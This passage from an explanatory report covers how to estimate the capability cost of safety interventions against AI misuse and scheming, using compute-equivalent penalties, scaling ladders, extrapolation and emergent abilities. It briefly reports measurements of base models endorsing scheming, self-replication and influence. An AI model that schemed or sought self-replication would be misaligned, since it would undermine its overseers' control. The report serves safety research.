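### Gradient masking: one intervention, several penalties

Shilov and colleagues carried out the whole conversion for selective gradient masking (SGTM), which they designed to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. SGTM is a safeguard against misuse rather than scheming, but the arithmetic is the same. They removed biology, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, from models trained on English Wikipedia.

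In each of the model's blocks, the method reserves one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units for biology. Training on articles labelled as biology updates only these parameters. On a sample of the other articles, the network trains with the reserved parameters switched off. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero, which ideally removes the biology knowledge.

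The team compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed articles labelled as biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. The strict filter also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. All the treated models had 254 million parameters, and each reported loss is an average over three runs.

For the baseline curve, the team trained four models, with 34, 64, 125 and 254 million parameters, on 20 tokens of unfiltered text per parameter. They fitted a power law without a floor to the losses on each of three sets of test articles: biology, the subjects closest to biology, and general knowledge (culture, geography and history). They then converted each treated model's loss on each set into baseline compute. The penalties outside biology were as follows.

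| Test articles | SGTM | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects close to biology | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| General knowledge | 5% | −10% | −15% |

On biology, the penalty was 99% for SGTM, and 95% and 96% for the filters. A high penalty here is a success because the aim was to make the model bad at biology, so it serves as the safety target. If the developer wants a biology penalty of at least 95%, all three methods qualify, and the weak filter has by far the lowest capability cost. If the developer wants at least 98%, only SGTM qualifies, and the capability cost is 38% in the neighbouring subjects and 5% in general knowledge.

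The negative penalties mean that the filtered models did better on general knowledge than the baseline did with the same compute. Shilov and colleagues explain that the filtered models trained for the same number of steps, so more general text replaced what the filters removed. This is plausible but may not be the full explanation, because removing 3.7% of the tokens leaves room for only about 4% more of everything else, and a gain worth 10% of the compute seems large for that. Perhaps the model also had more capacity to spare for other subjects, or the fitted curve is slightly off. In any case, the gain is not a benefit of safety, since the baseline could have had it too.

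The paper gives two values for SGTM's penalty on general knowledge: 5% in the main results, and 6% in the introduction and at the end of the appendix on compute. The discrepancy is harmless, but it indicates how precise such figures are. With an exponent of 0.10, a 5% penalty corresponds to a loss 0.51% above the baseline and a 6% penalty to one 0.62% above it, a difference of about a tenth of a percent.

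A bigger uncertainty comes from fitting a curve without a floor. If the true curve has one, it flattens as compute grows, and a straight line through four points on a log-log plot will be too steep at the largest size. The treated models are that size, so the real penalty on general knowledge could be well above 5%. The 99% penalty for biology is also uncertain, because it corresponds to 1% of the largest baseline model's compute, and the smallest baseline model used about 1.8%. It is safer to conclude that the biology penalty is probably above 98%.

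The penalties also depend on which version of the model the developer releases. With SGTM, a single training run could produce two models: one with the reserved parameters intact, for vetted users such as medical researchers, and one without them for everyone else. This fails with the settings used above because the intact model already has an 85% penalty in biology. A looser setting, which lets biology articles update more of the network, reduced that penalty to 30%, with a 3% penalty in neighbouring subjects and a 1% gain in general knowledge. Removing the reserved parameters from this looser model gave a biology penalty of 88%, lower than either filter's.

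### Token filtering: a large slowdown that is not a cost

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports much larger numbers. The team trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping everything else, including biology. A small classifier marked individual medical tokens in the training text. In the most effective variant, the team replaced each marked token with a placeholder that the model was not trained to predict. For comparison, they trained other models on text from which a classifier had removed whole documents.

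To convert loss into compute, the team plotted the baseline models' losses against compute on logarithmic scales and drew straight lines between neighbouring points. Within the range of the baselines, this method requires no estimate of the loss floor. For the largest models, token removal gave a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold on medical text, meaning that an ordinary model would have reached the same medical loss with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. Document filtering gave a slowdown of about 30-fold.

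Expressed as penalties, these are 99.99% and 97%, which look almost alike. Percentages are a poor way to report very large effects because every slowdown greater than tenfold falls between 90% and 100%. The biology results above have the same problem, since 95% means a 20-fold slowdown and 99% means a 100-fold one.

The 7,000-fold figure probably depends on extrapolation. If training tokens grow in proportion to parameters, the smallest model in the series used about 1/890 of the largest model's compute. Since 1/7,000 is well below that, the line seems to extend past the smallest model. The 30-fold figure is well within the range.

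Both slowdowns measure how well filtering removed medical capability, so the 7,000-fold figure is not the unintended loss, which is whatever the models lost in other subjects. In the study's 1.8-billion-parameter models, token filtering slightly lowered benchmark scores in biology and had no visible effect on other sciences or on subjects outside science. This is encouraging, but a one-point loss would be easy to miss, and if doubling the compute added four points, it would equal a 16% loss of effective compute. The smaller models were too weak to give any signal on these benchmarks, so there was no series of baseline scores for converting a loss into effective compute.

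The study also compared token filtering with document filtering, using models with 521 million parameters. At the same loss on medical text, token filtering gave a lower loss on biology, probably because document filtering removes more non-medical text. The document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical.

### No single number for a model

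Each conversion above applies to only one kind of text. SGTM has a penalty of 5% on history and 38% on chemistry and medicine, and neither figure is the penalty for the model as a whole. Results differ even more between benchmarks. Davidson and colleagues estimated that Google's further training of a language model on carefully cleaned mathematics and science papers was equivalent to using 1,700 times the compute on MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems, and 5 times on GSM8K, a school mathematics test. They suspected that some of their highest estimates were artefacts of the curve they had assumed.

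InstructGPT, whose alignment taxes Leike discussed, is a similar case. Davidson and colleagues estimate that its extra training improved human ratings of how well it followed instructions by as much as using more than 3,900 times the training compute would have. They consider this estimate too optimistic because the extra training optimised for those ratings. On some language benchmarks, the improvement was equivalent to using more than 130 times the compute, while on many others there was none.

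Converting a benchmark score requires a curve as well. If each multiplication of compute by a factor k adds s points, a loss of d points is a penalty of

1 − k^(−d/s)

In one case that Davidson and colleagues examined, about 200 times more compute raised a score on mathematics problems from 52% to 72%. At that rate, a loss of two points would be a penalty of 41%. Some of their estimates are based on very little data. For one question-answering test, they had only two models, which differed tenfold in compute and by 15 points in score. They used that slope to convert a gain of 39 points into a CEG of about 400, an estimate they call very uncertain. If the two models had differed by 20 points, the CEG would have been about 90.

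The formula is unreliable where the curve is flat. If extra compute hardly improves a score, because the benchmark is nearly solved or because no model of that size can do it, then s is close to zero and a trivial drop in score converts into an enormous compute penalty. Davidson and colleagues warn that a high CEG may only show that more training compute doesn't help on that test. The measure is meaningless for tasks that no baseline model could do at any size, such as browsing the web without a browser. Hernandez and Brown recommend looking at the whole curve of performance against compute when a single ratio would be extremely large.

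A developer that wants one number anyway can pool the tests before converting. For its baseline models, it could plot compute against loss on a mixture of text that resembles what its customers do, or against a capability index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. Pooling reduces noise, but the result depends on how the tests are weighted. Suppose, for illustration, that the two kinds of test article in the SGTM experiment had the same baseline loss and an exponent of 0.10. A mixture of 90% general knowledge and 10% subjects close to biology would then give a penalty of about 9%, while an equal mixture would give 23%.

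## Extrapolating the penalty to frontier scale

SGTM's 5% penalty on general knowledge comes from models with 254 million parameters, each trained with roughly 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. *Predictable Scale* (2025) reports that state-of-the-art runs often use more than 10²⁵ FLOP, over a million times as much. The penalty may change with compute, so to forecast it at that scale, the developer needs a ladder (a series of paired runs of increasing size) and an assumption about how the penalty changes beyond the largest run.

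### Three forms of the penalty

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, replace the single compute-equivalent gain with a function f(C). By their definition, a run with recipe A and compute C performs as well as a run with recipe A′ and compute C/f(C). If A is the treated recipe and A′ the ordinary one, the compute penalty at each scale is

p(C) = 1 − 1/f(C)

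If f is constant, so is the penalty. The two loss curves are then parallel on logarithmic axes, and a developer that measures a 5% penalty in small runs can expect the same penalty at the frontier.

The intervention may instead change the scaling exponent. Suppose that the part of the loss above the floor is aC^(−b) for the baseline and a′C^(−b′) for the treated recipe. Setting them equal, as in the conversion to effective compute, gives

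−ln(1 − p) = constant + (1 − b′/b) ln C

This is a straight line against the logarithm of compute. If b′ is smaller than b, the penalty grows with compute even if the developer changes nothing. With b = 0.100 and b′ = 0.098, every tenfold increase in compute removes another 4.5% of the remaining effective compute. Over four such increases, a recipe that started with no penalty would reach a penalty of 17%. If b′ is larger than b, the penalty shrinks and eventually becomes a gain.

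An intervention can also raise the floor. A filter would do this if it removed facts that a model can't work out from the remaining text, and so might a rule that rewards only the steps an overseer understands. If the floor rises by h and nothing else changes, then

−ln(1 − p) = (1/b) ln(1 + hC^b/a)

The penalty starts out negligible, but while it is small it grows by a factor of about 10^b with each tenfold increase in compute. It eventually approaches 100%, because the baseline keeps improving while the treated recipe levels off. The catch-up compute becomes infinite even earlier, once the baseline's loss falls below the treated recipe's floor. Gundlach and colleagues mention this case, where a recipe plateaus and the compute-equivalent gain is undefined.

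### Evidence that recipe changes depend on scale

Earlier research estimated that algorithmic progress made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues tested well-known improvements one at a time in a small model, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. They attribute the gap to a few improvements that are worth much more at large scale.

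The main one is the move from LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network, to Transformers, the architecture of current language models. Both were trained at a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters. Power laws fitted to their losses above a floor of 1.9 had an exponent of 0.093 for the Transformers and 0.067 for the LSTMs. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 above it.

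Most other changes seemed to have a constant effect. When the team reverted four newer Transformer components at once, the exponent fell only from 0.093 to 0.089, and they treat these components as independent of scale. That is reasonable for explaining a 22,000-fold gain, but a developer worried about a 5% or 20% penalty can't ignore the difference. Taken at face value, it would remove another 9% of the remaining effective compute with every tenfold increase in compute, or about a third over four such increases.

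They also analyse a change that fits none of the three forms. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended spending most of any extra compute on a larger model and relatively little on more data. DeepMind researchers found in 2022 that model and data should grow equally, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling. Gundlach and colleagues take DeepMind's fitted law as true and derive a formula for the compute that a developer wastes by following the older rule. It gives these penalties:

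| Training compute (FLOP) | Penalty for following the older rule |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 32% |
| 10¹⁸ | 7% |
| 10¹⁹ | 1% |
| 10²⁰ | 18% |
| 10²² | 71% |
| 10²⁶ | 99% |

A developer with a ladder of models from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP would see the penalty disappear and conclude that the older rule was harmless. These numbers come from a formula, not from training runs, but the older rule was a real mistake. Later researchers traced it partly to the small models used in the original study and to how the study counted parameters.

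Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, measure such trends directly. They divide the error in a treatment condition by the error in a baseline condition and fit a power law to the ratio:

G(C) = γC^Δβ

Here γ sets the initial gap, and Δβ is the baseline's exponent minus the treatment's. The gap widens with scale if Δβ is positive and narrows if it is negative. The team interprets the sign only when it is significant at the 5% level in a bootstrap test, which refits the law to resampled data. Fitting the ratio also helps in estimating a penalty because errors common to both arms cancel. If the baseline has no floor, −ln(1 − p) = (ln γ + Δβ ln C)/b.

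One study trained 255 models with 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP and mostly compared kinds of test text rather than training recipes. Gaps between academic subjects narrowed as compute increased. On one training corpus, the loss on humanities questions started 29% worse than on science and mathematics questions and ended within 5%. Gaps between varieties of English moved in different directions. Relative to American English, Canadian English improved by 0.3% to 0.5% with each tenfold increase in compute, while Sri Lankan English fell behind by 0.5% to 0.9%. On one corpus, Nigerian and Singaporean English started within a percentage point of each other, but by 10²⁰ FLOP Nigerian English was about 5% behind American English and Singaporean English about 2%.

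Even these small percentages matter, because with b = 0.10 a loss ratio that worsens by 0.5% per tenfold increase adds roughly five points of penalty each time. Held and colleagues found that the gaps between varieties of English changed when they enlarged the model but barely changed when they only trained the same model on more text. A ladder that varies only the amount of data to save money could therefore miss the trend.

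In a side experiment, the team compared optimizers, the algorithms that turn error signals into parameter updates. Muon was clearly ahead in small models, but its advantage shrank as the models grew. Methods designed for stability helped more at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues, by contrast, found that the effect of replacing the standard optimizer with a simpler one depended little on scale, so results for one pair of optimizers evidently don't carry over to another.

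The best evidence from an actual safety intervention is in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, where the slowdown on medical text grew steadily from the smallest models to the largest. On that text, the filtered models had a flatter scaling curve than the baseline. The team also fitted simple classifiers to the models' internal activations to distinguish medical tokens from other tokens. The classifiers were less accurate on small filtered models than on the baseline, but the difference closed with scale. One intervention can therefore have a growing penalty on some abilities and a shrinking one on others, which is a reason to extrapolate each important ability separately before pooling them.

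This evidence mildly supports assuming a constant penalty when an intervention makes a small change to architecture or training procedure. The assumption is weaker for filters and added documents. Gundlach and colleagues did no experiments on datasets, and they note that researchers generally expect data to influence scaling exponents.

Capability cost is defined at a fixed safety target, so the strength of the intervention can vary. If larger models need a stronger intervention to reach the target, the penalty can grow with scale even if it stays constant at each strength. Held and colleagues provide limited evidence on how untreated models change with scale. They measured the probability that their models gave to answers endorsing various risky attitudes. Endorsement of self-improvement, influence and self-replication rose with compute, while endorsement of scheming changed by less than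 0.1 percentage points per tenfold increase. These were base models choosing between written answers, well below frontier scale, so the nearly flat result for scheming is only weak reassurance. The developer should measure how strong an intervention the target requires at every rung.

### Forecasting from 4%, 6% and 9%

Suppose a developer has done paired runs at 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP and found penalties of 4%, 6% and 9%. It plans a frontier run of 10²⁶ FLOP, four orders of magnitude beyond the largest pair.

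The values of −ln(1 − p) are 0.041, 0.062 and 0.094. If the penalty has levelled off, it stays at 9%. If −ln(1 − p) grows linearly in log compute, as it does when the exponent changes, the best-fit line rises by 0.027 per tenfold increase in compute and reaches 0.199 at 10²⁶, a penalty of 18%. If −ln(1 − p) grows geometrically, it multiplies by 1.52 per tenfold increase and reaches 0.503, a penalty of 40%. A raised floor produces roughly this geometric growth when b is about 0.18.

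The table shows what each assumption implies at sizes inside and outside the ladder.

| Compute (FLOP) | Measured | Levels off | Linear | Geometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | – | – | −1.5% | 1.7% |
| 10²⁰ | 4% | – | 3.8% | 4.0% |
| 10²¹ | 6% | – | 6.4% | 6.0% |
| 10²² | 9% | 9% | 8.8% | 9.0% |
| 10²³ | – | 9% | 11% | 13% |
| 10²⁶ | – | 9% | 18% | 40% |

If effective compute triples every year, the three forecasts amount to delays of about one month, two months and five and a half months, and management might accept the shortest delay but refuse the longest.

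The developer can't tell from these measurements which forecast is right. The geometric curve passes almost exactly through all three points, but the line is within 0.4 percentage points of each. With b = 0.10 and no floor, an error of 0.1% in the loss ratio moves the penalty by about one point, so the developer would need an extremely precise ratio to choose between the two. Other curves fit about as well. For example, a raised floor with the Chinchilla exponent of 0.154 implies penalties of 4.6%, 6.4% and 9.0% in the small runs and 32% at the frontier. If the standard error of each penalty is two points instead of one, the data are even compatible with a constant penalty of about 6%.

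The extrapolated penalty is highly uncertain even when the developer knows its functional form. If each penalty has a standard error of one point, the 95% interval at 10²⁶ is about 12% to 24% for the linear form and about 13% to 83% for the geometric form.

### Making the ladder more informative

Adding small runs is the cheapest improvement. In a straight-line fit with equal errors, the standard error of the forecast is

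σ√(1/n + (x − x̄)²/S)

where σ is the standard error of one measurement, n the number of rungs, x the log₁₀ of the frontier run's compute, x̄ the average for the rungs, and S the sum of their squared distances from that average. For the three rungs above, the multiplier on σ is 3.6. Adding pairs at 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOP reduces it to 1.9, and the two extra pairs together use about a thousandth of the compute of the pair at 10²². A new pair at 10²³ would reduce it only to 2.1, for ten times the compute of the current largest pair.

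Small runs also help distinguish the forms. At 10¹⁸ FLOP, the linear form predicts a slight gain and the geometric form predicts a loss of 1.7%, a difference of about three points. At 10²³ FLOP, the predictions differ by about two points. The developer has the budget to repeat the smaller run many times, but perhaps not to repeat the larger one at all.

The extrapolation is reliable only if the smallest models follow the same scaling law as the large ones, and the error in OpenAI's early scaling rule is a reason not to assume they do. If the smallest models deviate from the trend because of poor tuning or an odd ratio of vocabulary to model size, they will change the slope of the whole fit. A developer should check whether the forecast changes much when the smallest model size is dropped. If it does, only larger runs can make the forecast more reliable.

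The developer can test each form directly by fitting it to the smaller pairs and recording its prediction for the largest before looking at the result. From the first two penalties in the example, the linear form predicts 8.0% at 10²² FLOP and the geometric form predicts 8.9%. The measured 9% slightly favours the geometric form, but an error of one percentage point would erase the difference. This test also spans only one order of magnitude, while the real forecast spans four. A better test would use pairs at 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP to predict the penalty at 10²² or 10²³.

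*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2025) tests ordinary scaling laws the same way, judging each by its error on a target model left out of the fit. According to MIT News, researchers Choshen, Andreas and Zhang collected 485 models from 40 families and fitted over 1,000 laws. They varied the number of models and the use of intermediate checkpoints to see which choices improved predictions. A developer could do the same with its own archive of paired runs.

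Reported intervals should include uncertainty about the functional form as well as the fit. Gundlach and colleagues' exponents have 95% intervals of at most ±0.001. But when they varied the gap between the Transformer and LSTM exponents by 25%, keeping the losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, their estimate of total algorithmic progress changed from 3,360-fold to between 485-fold and 35,860-fold. They expect tuning, the assumed floor and the choice of data to cause more error than the fitting does. For the example above, management should see "9% to 40%, depending on the functional form, with more uncertainty within each form" rather than a single figure of 18%.

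If the developer plans to use several interventions together, the ladder should also include runs with the full set. Gundlach and colleagues found that the gains from individual improvements did not multiply. Separate tests of four Transformer components predicted a combined gain of 3.55-fold, but the actual gain was 1.33-fold. Predictions of the combined penalty may be just as far off, in either direction.

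### A geometric account of the tax

Ladders are expensive to train. *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) proposes a way to predict the capability penalty of alignment by inspecting a model before aligning it. A language model represents text internally as a list of d numbers, or a point in d-dimensional space. Young assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in this space, v, and that each capability i has a direction cᵢ along which performance improves fastest. Alignment training shifts the model's representations by a small amount, up to a budget B.

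The tax rate for a capability is the squared cosine of the angle between its direction and the safety direction:

τᵢ = (v · cᵢ)²

If the directions are perpendicular, the rate is 0, and the developer can increase safety without affecting that capability. For all capabilities together, τ is the squared length of v's projection onto the span of the capability directions. The largest safety gain that leaves every capability unchanged is B√(1 − τ). If τ = 0.19, for example, keeping every capability unchanged reduces the largest possible safety gain by 10%.

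In principle, researchers could estimate these directions from a base model's activations and calculate the rates before any alignment training. They would then know which capabilities were at risk and could design the training to protect them.

Young also derives how the rate changes with model size, and splits it into two parts:

τ ≈ τ₀ + m′/d

The first part, τ₀, comes from capabilities that inherently overlap with safety. Young's example is persuasive writing, which may need the same skills as manipulation, such as modelling what a reader believes. Making the model larger would not separate them. The second part comes from crowding. A model represents more features than it has dimensions, so unrelated directions overlap slightly by chance. The squared cosine of two random directions averages 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions. With m′ = 200 unrelated capabilities, this part is 0.1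 in a model with 2,000 dimensions and 0.01 in one with 20,000. However, if the number of capabilities grows in proportion to d, this part does not shrink.

A developer could test this on a ladder by plotting the rate for each task against model width. A rate that keeps falling suggests accidental overlap, which scaling will reduce, and one that levels off above zero suggests a lasting trade-off.

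The account is still untested. Young reports no experiments and leaves the scaling test to future work. Several earlier results are consistent with it. In one, a method that keeps safety updates away from capability directions loses less than 1% on most benchmarks, with exceptions in mathematics and coding. Young does not count these results as evidence, since any theory that allows a range between full conflict and independence would fit them too.

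Another problem is that the rate is the same whether safety training would damage a capability or improve it, because squaring the cosine discards its sign. Young describes nearly parallel directions as the hardest case, in which each gain in safety brings a roughly equal loss of capability. But by Young's own definitions, a shift along two parallel directions increases both, and the conflict arises when the directions are opposed. A developer using this method would have to look at v · cᵢ itself.

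Even if the theory is right, it would help with only some decisions. It describes small changes to an existing base model, so it applies to post-training but not to a filter that changes what the base model learns. The developer also can't measure the frontier base model's directions until it has paid to pretrain the model. And τ is not a share of compute, so the developer would still need experiments to convert it into a penalty.

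### How capability forecasts have fared

Developers have a better record of forecasting capability itself. OpenAI closely predicted GPT-4's final loss. It also closely predicted the model's pass rate on a set of Python problems, using runs with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

Accuracy on a benchmark is harder to extrapolate than loss because it can stay near chance and then rise quickly. Meta's Llama 3 team therefore forecast accuracy in two stages, and Held and colleagues adopted the method. The forecaster first fits a scaling law for the loss on the correct answers, then a second curve, usually S-shaped, from loss to accuracy. The second curve can include data from other organisations' models, even if their training recipes differ. Held and colleagues fitted theirs to their own models and checked it on three outside families, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 3, where accuracy also followed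 loss closely.

The result depended on the question format. On MMLU, when models chose between the letters A to D, scale explained only 28% of the variation in loss, though the best model scored 82.0%. When models had to give the probability of the full answer without seeing the options, scale explained 68%, but the best score was 57.7%. When models saw the options and were scored on the full answer text, scale explained 61% and the best score was 81.3%. An intervention may also change accuracy at a given loss, for example by changing how a model responds to multiple-choice questions, so a developer forecasting a penalty should fit the second stage to treated models as well as baseline ones.

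*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) used about 100 public models instead of training new ones. It found that a few dimensions of capability explain most benchmark results, and that model families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability. The study used simpler tests to predict how well GPT-4 and similar models perform as agents. It also predicted how much techniques such as step-by-step reasoning would help as models improved, which is similar to forecasting a penalty. But a method based on public models needs many models with the intervention and many without it, and few interventions against scheming are likely to meet that condition.

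More recent studies disagree about how reliable the standard curves are. *Predictable Scale*, which draws on about 1,000 trained models, reports that findings from small experiments often fail to transfer to production scale. It proposes a new law, Farseer, that allows for more interaction between model size and data than the Chinchilla law does, and claims better extrapolation. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) fits another new law to five published sets of training runs, including those behind Chinchilla and Farseer. Public data can also be limited. DeepMind never released the raw Chinchilla results, so other researchers had to read 245 data points off its figures. The original fit put the loss floor at 1.69, and a later team that refitted the same data got 1.8. In the earlier example, where a loss of 2.00 rises by 1%, a difference of that size moves the penalty from about 35% to 47%.

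The penalty is a small difference between two large forecasts, so a forecast can be excellent for planning a model and still be useless for estimating the penalty. Nobody would have considered it a failure if OpenAI had missed GPT-4's loss by 1%. But with an exponent of 0.10 and no floor, a 1% error in the loss of one arm changes the penalty by nearly ten percentage points. The record of either forecast alone is therefore little evidence of how accurate the difference is.

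### The missing untreated twin

OpenAI could check its forecast of GPT-4's loss by finishing GPT-4. To check a forecast penalty in the same way, a developer would need to train two frontier models, one with the intervention and one without, and it has a commercial reason to train only one. The finished model, trained with the intervention, directly tests only the treated ladder's forecast of its loss. If that forecast was correct, the developer has some reason to trust the baseline ladder too, because it used the same methods. But the developer could not detect a 1% error in the baseline forecast from the finished model.

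Branching from a shared checkpoint can supply part of the missing comparison. Suppose the intervention occurs in the last tenth of base-model training, as in one version of *Alignment Pretraining*. The developer saves the model nine-tenths of the way through training, then finishes it twice, with and without the intervention. The second branch adds 10% to the training compute, rather than the 100% a second full run would add, and the comparison is still at full scale. The same approach works for reward rules in RL, where both branches start from one pretrained model. Branching can't measure the effect of a filter applied from the start of training, because the shared checkpoint has already been trained on filtered data. A short branch may also miss effects that build up slowly.

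Some developers train a helpful-only version of a model, which follows instructions without having learned to refuse harmful requests. Comparing it with the release version gives an estimate of how much refusal training reduces capability. The comparison misses the effect of any earlier intervention, because both models received it. The two versions may also have received different amounts of data and tuning, in which case part of the gap comes from one being trained less carefully. Refusals also need to be handled separately, because a benchmark will score a refused question as wrong even if the model could have answered it.

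Training a large pair below frontier size is a more general solution, because it works for any kind of intervention, including filters. For a frontier run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a pair at 10²⁴ would add 2% to the total compute. In the example above, the three forecasts at that size are 9%, 14% and 20%, so even a single pair with an error of one or two points can rule out at least one of them. The pair still leaves two orders of magnitude of compute to extrapolate across.

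A developer could also wait several years to train the untreated twin. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. If that continues, a run that uses the whole frontier compute budget today will use about a seventeenth of the frontier budget in two years and a seventieth in three. The developer would have to keep the original data, code and settings. The result would come too late to influence the original model, but it would show whether the forecast from the small runs was right, and so how far to trust the next forecast.

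## How emergent abilities and inverse scaling mislead small-scale estimates

Extrapolation relies on small models showing the start of the trend that larger ones will follow. For some abilities they don't, and paired small runs can then mislead in three ways. If neither model in a pair has the ability, the developer sees no cost, whatever the intervention would do to a larger model. If the ability improves slowly at first and steeply later, the estimated cost is the wrong size. And if the intervention hurts small models but helps large ones, or the reverse, the estimated cost has the wrong sign.

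### Abilities that small models lack

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The paper concludes that extrapolating the performance of smaller models is not enough to predict such an ability.

Small-scale tests can also miss the damage an intervention does to an emergent ability. On a test of 1,000 questions with four options each, a model that guesses scores about 25%, with a standard error of 1.4 points. If the treated and untreated small models both guess, their scores differ only by chance, even if the intervention would destroy the ability at frontier scale. A weak baseline is nearly as uninformative. If the untreated model scores 28%, a treated model that has lost the ability completely still scores about 25%, a drop of only three points.

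Some interventions against scheming put at risk abilities that emerge only in larger models. Training on shorter episodes may impair work on projects that take days, and filtering discussion of AI from the training data may impair the design of safety experiments. A 1-billion-parameter model can do neither task, however the developer trains it.

### Whether the metric creates the jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many apparent jumps in ability come from how researchers score the test. As models grow, the probability of getting each token right may improve smoothly, while a score that gives credit only for a perfect answer stays near zero and then rises sharply. Quanta Magazine reports that when they scored addition by counting correct digits and not just correct sums, larger models improved gradually.

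A hypothetical task shows how this distorts a cost estimate. The answer has ten tokens, and the model gets each one right independently with probability *p*, so its exact-match score is *p*¹⁰. The loss per token, −ln *p*, halves with every tenfold increase in compute. The intervention has a constant compute penalty of 20%, which raises the loss per token by about 7% at every model size.

| Relative compute | Baseline, each token | Baseline, exact match | Treated, exact match | Gap (points) |
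|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 0.005% | 0.002% | 0.002 |
| 10 | 61% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.2 |
| 100 | 78% | 8.2% | 6.9% | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 88% | 28.7% | 26.3% | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 94% | 53.5% | 51.3% | 2.3 |

On a test of 1,000 problems, both of the smallest models would almost certainly score zero. With ten times the compute, the developer could expect about seven correct answers from the baseline and five from the treated model. If the developer assumed that this gap of 0.2 percentage points would persist, it would underestimate the drop in accuracy at 1,000 units of compute by a factor of 12. If it instead measured the loss per token and converted that into effective compute, it would find a 20% penalty in every row.

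Better metrics do not remove every jump. According to later work by Zhao and colleagues, Schaeffer's team itself found that performance still jumped on 8% of the most jump-prone datasets in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested partly trained models on MMLU and on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions. They measured accuracy, the probability of the correct choice, and the Brier score, which is the squared error of the model's probabilities. The last two measures are continuous, but all three began to improve only after the pretraining loss fell below a threshold. On this account, improvement depends on the loss a model has reached, whether through more parameters or more data.

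Some tasks are also impossible for a small model. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval task that a Transformer needs a minimum number of layers to solve at a given difficulty. This is a counterexample to the claim that jumps in ability are always artefacts of the metric, though we can't infer from it how many useful abilities have such a requirement.

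*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, discusses whether an ability still counts as emergent if it jumps under one metric but improves smoothly under a finer one. A developer doesn't have to settle this, because a two-stage forecast like the Llama 3 team's converts the smooth metric into the score customers care about. In the invented task, the second stage is the formula *p*¹⁰, which assumes that errors are independent, and this is rarely true of real tasks.

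### Runs that learn a skill and runs that don't

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer a third explanation, which partly agrees with both camps. They trained small Transformers on addition, with 200 random seeds at each size, and tested them on sums longer than any in the training data. At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, those that had learned a method that worked on longer sums and those that had not. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. The clusters remained when they used a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer.

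The team found similar clusters in language models. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer of a 500-million-parameter Qwen model, using 80 seeds, and retrained it on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, one group of runs scored near 0% because it had not relearned the answer format, and the other scored 25% or more. A 1.5-billion-parameter version consistently scored around chance or better. Resetting two layers takes less compute than full pretraining but is only a substitute for it, so the clusters may be less pronounced in models trained from scratch.

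When some training runs learn a skill and others don't, an intervention can change the chance of learning it without changing how well a successful run performs. Suppose a run scores 80% if it learns the skill and 0% if it doesn't, and the intervention lowers the chance of learning it from 60% to 50%. The intervention then lowers the average score by 8 points. But if each run with the intervention is paired with a run without it, half of the pairs would show no gap, 30% would show a loss of 80 points, and 20% would show a gain of 80. Detecting the difference reliably would take about 385 pairs. At frontier scale, nearly every run might learn the skill with or without the intervention, in which case the loss could disappear.

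Zhao and colleagues found a minimum size for addition, since models with a single layer never learned the general method, however wide they were. But some runs succeeded at sizes well below those where most runs did. A developer that trains models with many different seeds may therefore detect an ability, and an intervention's effect on it, at a size where a single run would probably show neither.

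### Trends that reverse

On some tasks, larger models do worse, which researchers call inverse scaling. The best-known examples no longer hold for newer models. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest launched in 2022, rewarded people for finding such tasks. In one of them, hindsight neglect, models had to judge whether a bet had been a good decision given the odds. Larger models of the time tended to judge by whether the bet had won.

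Some of these trends later reversed. In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (2023), Wei, Kim, Tay and Le tested a larger model on tasks from the contest and found that performance on several of them fell with size and then rose again. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report showed that GPT-4 also reversed the trend on hindsight neglect. A developer with only the earlier models would have seen a consistent decline over several sizes, and extrapolating from it would have produced a wrong forecast.

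Zhao and colleagues show that average accuracy can fall as models grow even while the runs that learn the skill keep improving. This happened on a counting task over some ranges of model size, because fewer runs learned the skill. If a developer's treated models get worse from one model size to the next, the developer should check whether all the runs got worse or just more of them failed.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) identified tasks on which models became less accurate when they reasoned for longer. An alignment intervention could therefore appear to reduce capability at one reasoning length and improve it at another, so developers should compare models with and without the intervention at several lengths.

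### From tax to bonus

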